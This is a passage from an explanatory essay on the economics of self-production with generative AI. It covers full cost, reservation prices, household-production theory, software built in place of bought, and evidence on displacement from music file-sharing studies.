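# What happens to a market when buyers can generate the product themselves

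## What changes when buyers can make the product themselves

Generative AI models turn a written request into text, an image, a song, a design or working software. People and firms used to buy these things from professionals, make them by hand, or go without. Now they can also generate them for a small fee and some of their own time. Economists who study this change want to know which buyers stop buying, what sellers then charge and earn, and whether people keep producing new work, including the work AI models learn from.

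Kanti Gouniyal opened a juice and bubble tea shop in London, Ontario, around September 2026. She photographs her drinks, asks ChatGPT to improve the pictures and turn them into posters, and pays about $30 a month for ChatGPT and the design tool Canva. According to La Vie Zine's *Some small businesses in London are using AI ads* (2026), designers and photographers had quoted her $500 to $1,000 for a package of photography and posters. Gouniyal says she has saved thousands of dollars, but also that the shop can't afford that kind of material yet, though it might in future. She is therefore counting savings on a purchase she wasn't about to make. Designers may not have lost any work from her so far, but they may lose a commission later if the shop does well and she is used to making her own posters.

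Other owners treat generated pictures as a stopgap. *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades* (Sataua, 2026) describes a Chicago deli that put up AI-made sandwich pictures while it waited for a sign with real photographs, so the photographer still gets paid. Nobody can tell from anecdotes how common each situation is, but the practice is widespread. In a survey by Adobe, which sells design software, half of small business owners said they used AI tools regularly, and 41 percent called cost the main barrier to outsourcing creative and marketing work.

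Gouniyal's work is an example of *self-production*, in which a buyer makes something for their own use that they would otherwise have had to buy. Her poster is a *generated substitute*, a new item made with an AI model that serves the purpose of a bought one without copying any single work.

The subscription is often the smallest part of the expense. *I asked Claude to help me design a logo* (Pathak, 2026) describes making a logo and an outdoor sign for the author's wife's dental practice in India while their designer was away. With his $20 plan for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the couple had a logo they liked within about an hour. But when he tried to put it on a sign, the curves were jagged at a height of four feet, the lettering lost its sharp edges whenever Claude thickened it, and the dimensions Claude gave for the sign maker were wrong. The designer came back, talked to the sign maker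 and redrew the logo. Pathak estimates that he lost two days of billable work.

Those two days belong to the *full cost* of self-production, which includes all the fees, time, checking and upkeep it requires of the buyer. It varies with the item as well as the model. For example, Pathak says he would happily use Claude for the clinic's landing page. Full cost also limits what a professional can charge. A buyer's *reservation price* is the most they will pay for the bought version given what they could make themselves, and it falls as the home-made version gets better or easier to make.

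### Why sellers need a price above the cost of a copy

An illustrator spends the same weeks drawing a set of icons whether one person downloads it or ten thousand do. Nearly all the cost comes before the first sale, and each further copy costs next to nothing. Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume that economists wrote for the US Copyright Office, explains why the maker of a creative work may never recover that initial cost. One person's use of the work leaves just as much of it for everyone else, and without help from the law the maker can hardly stop others from using it. Copiers skip the expense of creating the work, so competition among them pushes the price down towards the cost of one more copy, which for a digital file is close to zero.

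The arithmetic is short. If a work costs F to create and c per copy to supply, and Q people buy it, the maker breaks even at a price of

P = c + F/Q.

Suppose an illustrator does $2,000 worth of work to make a set of icons, and supplying each download costs her nothing. With 100 buyers, she needs $20 from each to recover her cost. If 40 of them generate their own icons instead, she takes in only $1,200 at that price. To break even, she would need $33.33 from each of the remaining 60, who may not be willing to pay it. Losing those sales doesn't reduce her costs, because she did the work before anyone bought the icons.

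One client pays the whole cost of creating a commissioned logo. A designer who loses the commission can sell the hours she would have spent on it, but only if she finds another client.

Copyright is the usual answer to the copying problem. It keeps copiers out, so that the maker can charge more than the cost of a copy. The price of this arrangement is that some people go without a work they would have enjoyed and that would have cost nothing to supply: somebody who would pay $5 for the icons does not get them at $20. And the barrier stops only rivals who copy the work. Another illustrator has always been free to draw different icons for the same purpose, and a buyer with an image model can now do much the same for herself. (Whether the model's developer needed permission to train on the first illustrator's drawings is a separate question.)

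### Copying, self-production and cheaper selling

Suppose a café wants background music. The owner could download an album without paying for it, which is copying, or piracy. She could ask a music model for three hours of quiet piano, which is self-production. Or she could go on buying licensed tracks from a musician who now writes them with AI at a fraction of the old cost, which is cheaper selling. In this third case the café still pays a seller, though perhaps a different one and perhaps less per track.

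Piracy, self-production and cheaper selling can each reduce what a human musician earns, but they affect different parts of the market. Piracy lets people have her album without paying, but it doesn't change her costs or add new music. With self-production, a café that generates its own piano music stops buying piano music. With cheaper selling, the café still buys, but tracks cost less to make and more people can offer them. A musician can gain from cheaper selling if her costs fall by more than her prices, but she gains nothing when the café stops buying.

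The same act can fall under two of these headings depending on the market, so anyone estimating an effect has to decide first which market they mean. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, in their chapter of the Lutes volume, discuss recording artists who buy songs from songwriters. If an AI model can produce good enough songs for much less, some artists will use it and songwriters will lose income, even if the output resembles no particular song. Such an artist is a buyer who has turned to self-production in the market for songs, but a seller whose costs have fallen in the market for records. Gouniyal's posters are likewise self-production in the market for design and a lower selling cost in the market for bubble tea.

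Reimers and Waldfogel also point out that some of these uses take nothing from anyone. For example, a beginner who could never have licensed a good song may be able to use a generated one to make a record that would not otherwise exist.

### How a generated substitute differs from a copy

A copy has the same shortcomings as the original. If an album is too loud for a café, pirating it doesn't solve the owner's problem, but she can generate a track as quiet as she likes, provided she can get the model to produce it.

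*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) builds this advantage into a mathematical model of a content marketplace. The model places buyers along a line from 0 to 1 according to their taste, with one creator at each end. A buyer at 0.3 who buys from the creator at 0 gets a work that is 0.3 away from what they wanted, and the model subtracts that mismatch from the value of the purchase. With AI, the same buyer gets an exact match but has to put in the effort of prompting. The paper cites two real examples, the stock photography sites Shutterstock and Adobe Stock, where customers can already generate an image to their own specification instead of buying one from a photographer.

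A generated item also has no single original. When someone pirates an album, an analyst can name the album whose sales are at risk, but a generated poster threatens no particular poster. Lutes explains that no output of a generative model corresponds one-to-one with a piece of its training data, and that as of early 2025 researchers had no practical way to work out how much any one work had contributed. Any damage is spread thinly across everyone who sells that kind of product. This is called *market dilution*, the loss of sales or income per work when a market fills with substitutes that copy no single work.

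Yet generated items do depend on past work as a whole. In Luo and colleagues' model, the marketplace's AI improves with the number of creators it learns from and the quality of their content. If a creator leaves and takes her work with her, the AI gets worse and prompting it can take more effort. Piracy doesn't have this dependence, since a pirated album sounds the same after the band breaks up. An AI model that has already been trained also does not get worse when an illustrator retires, so the dependence matters mainly for later AI models and for the marketplaces Luo and colleagues have in mind, where a licence to train on someone's work may run out or the supply of new work may stop.

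This raises a worry that has no close parallel in the piracy debate. *Training feedback* is the loop in which AI lowers creators' income, which changes the new work available to train later AI. *Market Design for AI* (2026) argues that if AI can take human work freely and then meet most of the demand for that work, people have much less reason to invest in making more. How much this matters depends on how much of the lost work is *training-worthy work*, meaning new human work that teaches an AI model something it could not learn from the work it already has. The thousandth stock photograph of a handshake probably teaches a model very little, while a recording in a style nobody has tried before is more likely to teach it something new. A market could lose many stock photographs without losing much training-worthy work, or the reverse.

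### What studies of AI in creative markets measure

Theorists can separate buyers making the product themselves from sellers making it more cheaply by assuming who uses the AI. Luo and colleagues assume the buyer does, and say in a footnote that they leave out tools that cut creators' own costs. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (2026) assumes the seller does. A creator can work by hand at a cost c or use AI at a cost δc, where δ lies between 0 and 1, and the AI version can be better or worse than the human one. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, also starts from creators who use AI to produce much more cheaply, and is concerned that their output will replace human-made work on platforms and contaminate the data for training later models. These last two papers are about sellers' lower costs and were not built to predict what happens when cafés generate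 their own music.

Self-production is hard to measure because it leaves no sales record. A marketplace can track listings, prices and purchases, but not the poster a shop owner made at her kitchen table. If a stock photography site sells fewer human-made pictures in the year after a good image generator appears, some customers may have started generating their own, and others may have bought AI-made pictures that other sellers uploaded to the site. Total purchases can help separate the two effects, since self-production lowers them and cheaper production by sellers tends to raise them, but the effects can cancel out when both happen at once. Many studies of AI in creative markets therefore measure the effect of cheaper production by sellers, or a mixture of the two, so readers interested in self-production have to check whether buyers or sellers used the AI.

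Much of this research relies on *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. If illustration jobs on a website fall from 100 a week to 70 after an image generator comes out, while house-painting jobs fall from 100 to 90, the generator's estimated effect is a loss of 20 illustration jobs a week. This estimate is correct only if both kinds of job would have changed by the same amount without the generator. Even then, it includes both jobs lost because clients made their own pictures and jobs lost because clients bought AI-made pictures from someone else.

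### The order of the analysis

When buyers can make a product themselves, some do and others still prefer to buy it. Their choices affect how many sales sellers lose and what prices they charge, which together determine sellers' income. The *displacement rate* is the number of sales lost for each item copied or self-produced. For example, if ten shop owners each generate a poster and three of them would otherwise have hired a designer, the rate is 0.3. Economists spent years trying to estimate the same quantity for pirated music. Prices depend on which buyers remain. They may be the ones who care most about quality, or merely the ones who haven't tried the new tools, and a seller would set a different price for each group.

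People who earn less from their work may not produce less of it. Some will carry on for less money, at least for a while, and some never did it mainly for money. *Crowding out* means a fall in human-made output, or in the number of human sellers, caused by AI-made substitutes. A market can suffer dilution without crowding out if everyone keeps working and earns less. It makes sense to consider training feedback only after looking at new work, because the feedback depends on how much of the missing work would have been worth training on.

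Adding up gains and losses requires all of these. Buyers' gains are measured by *consumer surplus*, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they give up. Pathak's two lost days reduce it. Gouniyal's posters probably add to it, even if no designer lost income. Remedies come last because a payment that replaces creators' lost income may not lead to any new work, and ordinary new work may do little to improve the next AI model.

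## Working out when a buyer will make instead of buy

A shop owner who can generate a poster has to compare it with a designer's on price, quality and the time it takes her. Households made the same comparison for bread, clothes and laundry long before AI, and economists have analysed it since the 1930s.

### Household work as production

In *Economics of Household Production* (1934), the American economist Margaret Reid counted an unpaid activity at home as production if the household could have paid someone else to do it. Cooking dinner counts because a household could hire a cook, but eating it doesn't because nobody else can eat your dinner for you. According to Wood, in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, most models of household production use this test to decide what to include. Wood objects that the test makes the market the standard for judging work done outside the market,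 but that is a smaller problem when the question is about lost sales.

Gouniyal's bubble tea posters pass Reid's test, since designers quoted her a price for the work. An evening of making silly songs with a music model is harder to classify, because a songwriter could supply the songs but not the fun of making them. An activity can also pass the test without anyone losing a sale, because Reid asked whether the household could have paid someone to do it, not whether it would have.

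Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, put a price on the time. He treated the household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' hours to make what it wants, such as a meal or an evening at the theatre. If one unit takes b units of goods at price p and t hours worth w each, its full cost is

full cost = p × b + w × t.

Suppose a business owner can make a poster with $1 of an AI subscription and half an hour of her time. The poster costs her $11 if her time is worth $20 an hour, and $51 if it is worth $100. Becker showed that when people's earnings rise, and their other income falls by enough to leave them no better off overall, they move away from things that take a lot of their time. This effect may keep well-paid owners buying posters. But AI also reduces the time it takes to make one, and that saving is worth the most to well-paid owners. If the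 same poster used to take three hours, AI saves the $20-an-hour owner $50 of her time and the $100-an-hour owner $250. Which of them stops buying first depends on how each got her posters before AI.

The hourly wage is only a rough guide to w. An employee on fixed hours can't earn more by working an extra hour, and some people enjoy making posters.

*Leisure, Home Production, and Work* (Reuben Gronau, 1977) distinguishes work at home from leisure. Work at home is anything you would rather have someone else do if they charged little enough, whereas nobody can take your leisure for you. A person with a paid job therefore divides her time among paid work, work at home and leisure. In Gronau's model, she keeps working at home until another hour there would produce goods worth less than an hour's pay. For example, suppose a business owner can earn $30 an hour, and making her own marketing material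 would save her $60 of purchases in the first hour, $35 in the second and $15 in the third. She makes her own material for two hours and buys the rest.

If AI triples what each hour produces, the third hour is worth $45, so she does that one too. Or she may finish all her own marketing in less time than she used to spend on part of it. Better tools can increase or decrease the time people spend making things for themselves, even when they buy less either way.

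### How readily people switch

Gronau's model treats a home-made good and a bought one as the same thing. In practice people swap some goods easily and others hardly at all. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is

σ = (% change in the ratio of home-made to bought goods) ÷ (% change in the price of buying relative to the cost of making).

If σ is 2 and buying becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to making, the ratio of home-made to bought goods rises by about 20 percent. If σ is 0, the ratio stays the same whatever their relative cost.

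The published estimates vary, partly because they measure different things. *Estimating Substitution Elasticities in Household Production Models* (Rupert, Rogerson and Wright, 1995) uses a long-running survey of American families and finds a high elasticity of substitution between home and market goods, at least for single women and married couples. *Life-Cycle Prices and Production* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) matches shoppers' purchases with time diaries and estimates an elasticity of about 1.8 between the time and goods used in home production. That is closer to the choice between chopping vegetables and buying them chopped than to the choice between cooking and eating out.

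*Home production as a substitute to market consumption?* measures how home production changed when falling house prices during the Great Recession left some people less able to buy things. Home production rose as bought consumption fell, with an elasticity of −0.65. This is a response to having less to spend, so it doesn't measure the same quantity as the 1.8. The study also found that people could replace only about 12 percent of their total consumption with home production. Generative AI probably raises that share, since few households could draw a logo or write software before.

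None of these studies covers generated images or songs. They average over cooking, cleaning, repairs and other household work, and they are a poor guide to the effects of a very large change in cost.

### What the washing machine did to laundries

In 1945 and 1946 the US Rural Electrification Administration timed a farm wife doing her laundry, first by hand and then with electric appliances. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports the results. By hand, a 38-pound load took her about 4 hours to wash and 4.5 hours to iron. With the appliances, it took 41 minutes to wash and 1.75 hours to iron.

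If her time was worth 50 cents an hour (an invented figure), the cost of a load fell from $4.25 to about $1.22, not counting the machines. A $150 set of appliances that lasts for 500 loads adds 30 cents a load, for a total of about $1.52. Before she had the machines, she would have paid a commercial laundry up to $4.25 for equally good work. Once she had them, even $3 was too much. Commercial laundries did a growing trade with American households in the 1920s, but lost much of it as home machines spread after the Second World War.

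Joann Vanek's *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) found that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. The time they spent on laundry also rose, which Vanek attributed to people owning more clothes and washing them more often. Some of the washing done at home replaced paying a laundry, but some was of clothes that people would once have worn for another day. An analyst therefore couldn't have told from the hours alone how much business the laundries were losing.

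### The decision rule

Suppose the bought version is worth B to someone, the version she can make is worth S, and making it has a full cost of k. If she buys at price P, she comes out ahead by B − P. If she makes it herself, she comes out ahead by S − k. She buys when

B − P ≥ S − k, which is the same as P ≤ (B − S) + k.

The right-hand side is her reservation price. A seller can charge her at most the extra value of the bought version plus the trouble it saves her. She can also go without, so her reservation price never exceeds B. If making the product herself would be more trouble than the result is worth (k greater than S), she ignores that option and will pay up to B, as she would have before AI.

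Buying also takes time. The buyer has to find an illustrator, explain what she wants and perhaps ask for changes. An analyst can subtract this time and effort from B, if B and k cover the same kinds of effort.

Suppose an illustration is worth $100 to each of 1,000 buyers, and the version they can generate is worth $80. Their full costs range evenly from $0 to $80, because some are quick with an image model and have time to spare, and others are slow or busy. A buyer's reservation price is the $20 difference in value plus her full cost, so reservation prices range from $20 to $100.

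At a price of $50, everyone whose full cost of generating is below $30 generates. That is 30/80 of the 1,000 buyers, or 375 people, and the other 625 buy. All 1,000 would have bought at that price if they couldn't generate, so the seller has lost 375 sales to a product that those customers all consider inferior.

The example also shows which improvements in AI matter most. If the generated version gets better and is worth $90 instead of $80, the number who generate rises from 375 to 500. If instead the quality stays the same and everyone's full cost halves, so that costs range from $0 to $40, it rises to 750. An image model that is easier to use could take more sales than one that makes better pictures. (The seller may respond by changing the price, which these figures leave at $50.)

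### What analysts leave out of full cost

The easiest mistake is to count only the fee. If an image costs $2 to generate, an analyst who makes this mistake would put everyone's reservation price at $22 and predict that all 1,000 buyers will leave. An analyst who makes the smaller mistake of counting the fee and the time spent prompting, but missing $20 of checking and risk for each buyer, will predict that everyone with a true full cost below $50 generates, which is 625 people instead of 375.

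Buyers usually notice the work of prompting, although they underestimate it, as Pathak did with his wife's clinic sign. They more easily overlook the work of checking, because it takes knowledge that they were paying the professional to have. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) mentions a physicist who supervised an AI agent writing scientific software. The agent's code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one of the calculations was physically invalid, an error that someone without the training would have missed.

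Liability enters the calculation as an expected cost. If there is a 2 percent chance that a generated logo resembles a competitor's trademark, and resolving the problem would cost $500, the buyer should add $10 to the cost of making the logo. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026 about which tasks they use AI for. Use was lowest in personal services and in tasks involving manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. They suggest that responsibility or liability may limit use where care or safety is involved. Clerical workers used AI less than one would expect from what it can do, perhaps because of rules on compliance and data privacy. The survey covered people using AI in their jobs, not customers deciding whether to buy, but a business that makes its own contracts or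 product labels has the same concerns.

Bick and colleagues also found that people who use AI for one thing tend to start using it for others, including outside work. One explanation is that people only have to learn to use it once. If so, someone should have to spend time learning for her first generated illustration but not for her tenth. The full cost of making something could then keep falling for years as people gain experience, even if the models stopped improving.

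People doing nearly identical work also differed widely in whether they used AI. No more than 70 percent of workers used it for any one task, and for most tasks fewer than half did. This variation is a reason to give buyers a range of full costs, as the example does. If every buyer had the same cost, all 1,000 would switch at the same price.

Upkeep hardly matters for a poster, which comes down when the promotion ends. For software it can be the largest cost of all.

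### Software that customers build for themselves

Many companies rent their software by subscription, an arrangement known as software as a service, or SaaS. AI coding agents, which write, test and revise programs over many steps, now let some of them build a replacement. Malo and colleagues set out what a customer would need to compare over a period of T months:

cost of buying = subscription fees + integration + administration + the cost of being locked in

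cost of building = writing + checking + moving data across + T months of hosting and upkeep + (chance of failure × cost of failure)

The customer builds if the total cost of building, adjusted for things that are hard to price such as convenience and trust, is lower than the total cost of buying. The replacement only has to do what that customer needs. A company that uses an image editor only for cropping and removing backgrounds doesn't have to rebuild the rest of it.

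The table applies this to an invented company that pays $300 a month for a project-tracking tool. It assumes a 5 percent chance of a failure that costs $10,000.

| Cost over three years | Buying | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $10,800 | |
| Integration, administration and lock-in | $1,200 | |
| Writing the tool | | $1,500 |
| Checking it | | $1,000 |
| Moving data across | | $1,000 |
| Hosting at $40 a month | | $1,440 |
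| Upkeep, two hours a month at $75 an hour | | $5,400 |
| Expected cost of failure | | $500 |
| Total | $12,000 | $10,840 |

The company should build the tool, though it would save much less than if the $1,500 for writing it were the only cost. Its reservation price, the monthly subscription at which building and subscribing cost the same in total, is about $268. If upkeep takes three hours a month instead of two, building costs $13,540, the reservation price rises to about $343, and the company should keep its subscription.

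AI has clearly made writing software cheaper. Malo and colleagues report that the length of programming task the best agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long it would take a person, has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. It is much less certain whether the costs of checking, upkeep and failures have fallen as much. One study they review found that AI tools sped up development at first but left code permanently more complex, which makes it harder to maintain. Upkeep also depends on other companies' decisions. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) points out that a firm that builds with AI owns its code but relies on an outside AI supplier, so it has partly swapped one vendor for another. Malo and colleagues expect narrow tools, such as screen recorders and programs that merge PDFs, to become worth building before large or heavily regulated systems do.

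Surveys suggest that many companies have already built software instead of buying it at least once. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, which Malo and colleagues cite, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Retool's *Build vs. Buy Shift* (2026) reports that 35 percent of teams had replaced at least one subscription, but Retool sells tools for building internal software and surveyed 817 of its own customers and builders. Of those respondents, 60 percent had built software without IT oversight in the past year, so some of their companies may not know what they are spending on checking and upkeep.

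One replaced tool could be a $10 subscription or a $1 million contract, and neither survey distinguishes between them. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* reports the savings at five companies with 20 to 70 staff. They dropped customer-management software from Salesforce and HubSpot and cut their software costs by 40 to 80 percent. However, five companies that made the news aren't a representative sample, and the savings don't account for the hours their staff spent building replacements.

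Spending records are better evidence. YipitData's *Is AI Replacing SaaS?* (2026) tracks software purchases at more than 900 mid-sized and 350 large companies. It classes 37 of the mid-sized companies as early adopters because they already spent an unusually large share of their software budget on AI in December 2024 and at least doubled their AI spending over the next year. By December 2025, these companies had cut the share of their spending that went to three project-management vendors by about 50 percent, while other mid-sized companies had cut it by about 20 percent.

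Part of that fall occurs because AI spending enlarges the total software budget. If a company spends $10 of a $100 software budget on project management, and its AI bill then rises from $10 to $40, the share drops from 10 percent to under 8 without any cancellation. The early adopters also spent fewer dollars on the three vendors, but the data don't show whether they built a replacement, moved to a cheaper vendor or had fewer employees who needed accounts. Large early adopters spent more on project management, and mid-sized ones devoted more of their budgets to customer-support software. If coding agents were making it cheap to replace software in general, the decline would probably be more consistent.

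The effect may appear first as lost new sales. In interviews for YipitData's *AI Early Adopter Series*, managers said they now look at whether AI can solve a problem before signing a multiyear contract. They add fewer users and new tools, but keep their core systems because replacing them is risky. EMARKETER's *Custom AI-coded apps help small firms trim SaaS expenses* cites the 97 percent renewal rate at ServiceNow, a large business software vendor, as a sign that its core business is intact. But that rate covers only existing customers, so it would stay the same if potential customers built their own tools.

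Total spending hasn't fallen. Malo and colleagues found that purchased software took a growing share of US investment and that installations of the commercial programs they tracked increased. Investors were more pessimistic, at least for a while. In February 2026 a sell-off took nearly $1 trillion off the value of software companies within days, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS for Lunch?*, though share prices reflect what investors expect customers to do later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the markets were wrong, because AI agents would use existing software instead of replacing it (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, so he has a commercial interest in their use.

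The missing evidence is a record of the same company building a tool and then cancelling or forgoing a particular purchase, with the costs of both. None of the data Malo and colleagues assembled links the two. It is reasonable to believe that some smaller companies are replacing some narrow tools, but no one has measured a rate of replacement that could be used in a calculation.

### What households did after they started using ChatGPT

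*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) is a much larger study of households, although it measures time, not spending. It uses browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. By the last quarter of 2024, 16.3 percent of households had used ChatGPT on those computers, with rates of 20.3 percent for high-income households and 13.3 percent for low-income ones. That fits Becker's point about who gains most from saving time, though high- and low-income households also differ in many other ways.

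Comparing users with non-users would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without ChatGPT causing the extra browsing. The researchers therefore needed an instrument, which is something that makes a household more likely to adopt ChatGPT but doesn't otherwise affect how its browsing changes. They used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had a language model list the five main activities on each website and classify which ones ChatGPT could help with or replace. A household's exposure was the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites where at least four of the five activities qualified, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet.

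Households with more exposure were more likely to have used ChatGPT, by about 2.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure (a typical difference between households). Blank and colleagues then compared browsing in 2024 with browsing in 2022 for 42,886 households, allowing for income, age, metropolitan area and the general mix of sites each had visited.

By one estimate, adopting ChatGPT multiplied the time households spent on leisure sites by about 4.5 and left time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, unchanged. Leisure's share of browsing rose by 31 percentage points, and the productive share fell by 21. Search and news sites lost share, and gaming sites gained it.

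The direction of the leisure estimate is more believable than its size, since the paper's statistics imply a 95 percent range from about 1.1 times to 18 times. The finding that productive time was unchanged is also imprecise, because its range includes both a fall of more than half and more than a doubling. The instrument could also fail if, for example, a household that spent 2021 on homework sites moved towards games by 2024 because a child finished school. More and less exposed households had similar trends in the year before ChatGPT came out, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

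The researchers conclude that people gamed more because ChatGPT helped them finish chores faster and they spent the time they saved on leisure. In the half hours when people used ChatGPT, about 80 percent of their browsing was on productive sites. Canva, the design tool Gouniyal pays for, was one of the sites that stood out most. Schubert explains in UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* that people who spend more time online would normally spend some of it on productive tasks. These households spent no more time on such tasks, so the researchers infer that they were getting more done per hour. Using a model, they estimate that efficiency rose by 76 to 176 percent. The estimate depends heavily on what they assume about how people value their time and how much ChatGPT improves leisure, and some other combinations of assumptions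 they tried give a gain of less than 2 percent.

None of this shows that households bought less. The records cover websites, but not purchases, phone use or anything people did offline. The share of browsing on shopping sites fell by 2.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from no change. People can also spend less time on a shopping site and buy just as much. Much of what ChatGPT replaced, such as searching and reading, was already free.

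Blank and colleagues give the example of a leaking tap. Someone might once have spent 20 or 30 minutes reading plumbing forums and watching videos, while ChatGPT can give instructions in under two. If she would have fixed the tap herself anyway, she only saves time, but if the instructions persuade her not to call a plumber, the plumber loses a sale. Her browsing records look the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which happened, just as the hours women spent on laundry couldn't be used to tell who had stopped sending it out.

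## Estimating how many sales are lost

If 1,000 people generate an illustration that a professional would have sold them for $50, it is tempting to say that illustrators have lost $50,000. But many of those people would never have bought one. At a displacement rate of 0.2, only 200 of them would have, and the loss is

1,000 × 0.2 × $50 = $10,000.

In the earlier example, 375 of 1,000 buyers generated their own illustration at a price of $50. All 375 would otherwise have bought one, so the displacement rate was 1. If 1,500 people who would never pay more than $40 for an illustration also generate one each, there are 1,875 generated illustrations but still only 375 lost sales, so the rate falls to 0.2. If 3,000 more people like them try the model out of curiosity, the rate drops below 0.08, although illustrators have lost no more sales. The rate depends on who uses the model, so it is risky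 to apply an estimate from one group of users to another.

The number of lost sales depends on what people would have bought if they couldn't have made or copied the item, which nobody can observe. Economists worked on this problem for music for more than a decade.

### Why people who downloaded music also bought more of it

Napster, the first popular program for swapping music files over the internet, appeared in 1999. Between 2000 and 2005, the number of CDs shipped in the United States fell by 25 percent. Record companies blamed file sharing and sued thousands of people for it. The economist Stan Liebowitz agreed that file sharing caused the decline, but he did not think that every download replaced a sale. In *Economists Examine File-Sharing and Music Sales* (2005), he wrote that he knew of no serious analyst who had ever claimed that.

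One obvious way to estimate lost sales is to compare people who download music with people who don't. Zentner (2006), in *Measuring the Effect of File Sharing on Music Purchases*, did this with a 2001 survey of 15,000 Europeans and found that regular downloaders were more likely to buy music. This doesn't mean that downloading led anyone to buy, because people who love music tend to both download and buy more of it.

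Comparing albums has the same problem. Rob and Waldfogel (2004), in *Piracy on the High C's*, give the example of two record shops. Almost nobody buys the same album at both, so a sale at one shop is a sale lost to the other. Yet the album's sales at both shops rise and fall with its popularity. Someone who looked only at the sales figures might conclude that sales at one shop increased sales at the other.

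An analyst of AI could easily make this mistake, because an advertising agency that generates thousands of images probably buys more photographs than a dentist who generates none. To avoid the mistake, researchers look for an instrument, which in studies of downloading is something that changes how much people download but doesn't otherwise affect what they buy. Blank and colleagues did the same for ChatGPT.

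### German school holidays

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, used German school holidays to estimate how file sharing affected sales. In 2002 Germans supplied about one in six of the files that Americans downloaded. During school holidays, German teenagers could spend more time online and stay up late enough to be online during the American evening, so Americans found songs more easily and downloaded them faster. The timing of these holidays has nothing to do with how much Americans want a particular album, because Germany's 16 states stagger them to reduce traffic jams and spread out tourism.

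The researchers matched logs from two file-sharing servers for the last 17 weeks of 2002 to weekly US sales of 680 albums. The logs captured only about one in 10,000 of the world's downloads, so each logged download represents about 10,000. In a simple comparison, each extra logged download was associated with about 1,093 extra sales. When the researchers compared each album only with itself in other weeks, the estimate fell to 277. When they used only the changes in downloading that German holidays produced, it fell to 3, with a margin of error of nearly 400 in either direction.

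That effect is indistinguishable from zero, but file sharing may still have done some harm. Across all their estimates, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf could rule out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums in 2002. A loss of that size would have been 3 percent of sales and a little under a third of that year's decline.

The method is best at detecting purchases that people skip in the week they download. Rob and Waldfogel objected that music files last, so a person might gradually stop buying albums without skipping a particular one in any given week. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf looked for effects delayed by up to six weeks and found none. They also looked at summers, when students leave their fast campus connections and the number of file sharers falls by about 12 percent. If file sharing was hurting sales, the share of albums sold in summer should have risen after Napster. It went from 37.0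 to 37.2 percent.

This second test could miss a large loss of sales. If file sharing had cut sales by 20 percent for most of the year and by 17.6 percent in summer, when there was 12 percent less of it, the summer share would have risen only to about 37.7 percent. That is within the range of the four years before Napster, 36.4 to 37.8 percent.

Liebowitz criticized the use of German holidays as an instrument. In *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* (2016), he calculated that the holidays accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the files available to Americans, far too few to measurably affect American downloading. He also complained that the download data had never been made public. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* (2016), Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf replied that he had wrongly left out students over 17 and children under 12. In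 one German survey, 11 percent of children aged 6 to 13 said they downloaded music at least once a week. The reply gives good reasons to think his figure is too low but doesn't offer a corrected one. Without the data, nobody else can check whether the holidays had the effect on downloading that the estimate requires.

### Asking students what they bought

Rob and Waldfogel studied people instead of albums. In the winter of 2003–04 they asked 412 students at four American universities which albums they had bought and which they had downloaded. Among albums obtained in the past year, each one a student downloaded went with about 0.2 fewer purchases, after allowing for income, race and interest in music. The average student had downloaded 1.24 albums and bought 2.61. Without downloading, they would have bought about

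2.61 + 0.2 × 1.24 = 2.86

albums, so downloading reduced their purchases by about 9 percent.

A rate of 0.2 is probably too low, because a survey question about interest in music can't fully account for how keen some people are. Rob and Waldfogel therefore used broadband access and each student's university as instruments, which gave estimates from 0.25 to 1.47. The highest would mean that each downloaded album replaced almost one and a half purchases, which is hard to believe and shows how imprecise these estimates are. University of Pennsylvania students, who mostly had fast connections in their dormitories, also came from much richer families, so the universities differed in more than their internet connections.

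The researchers also surveyed students about what the albums they owned were worth to them, and the answers depended enormously on the wording. Students said they would pay at most $12.70, on average, to replace a hit album they had bought, but would want an average of more than $50,000 to never hear it again. The $12.70 was less than many of them had paid, perhaps because they had grown tired of the music or never liked it as much as they expected.

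Rob and Waldfogel then asked 92 more students the most they would have paid for each album when they first got it, which is the reservation price that determines whether a download replaced a sale. They assumed that a student would have bought any downloaded album they valued at $15 or more at the time. On that assumption, downloading reduced spending on recent hit albums from $126 to $101 per student.

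Students' memories are imperfect, and some may not have wanted to admit to illegal downloading. The sample was also unusual, because these students had bought an average of 2.6 albums in the past year, compared with just under five for people in their early twenties, judging by national figures.

### Zentner's downloaders and Liebowitz's cities

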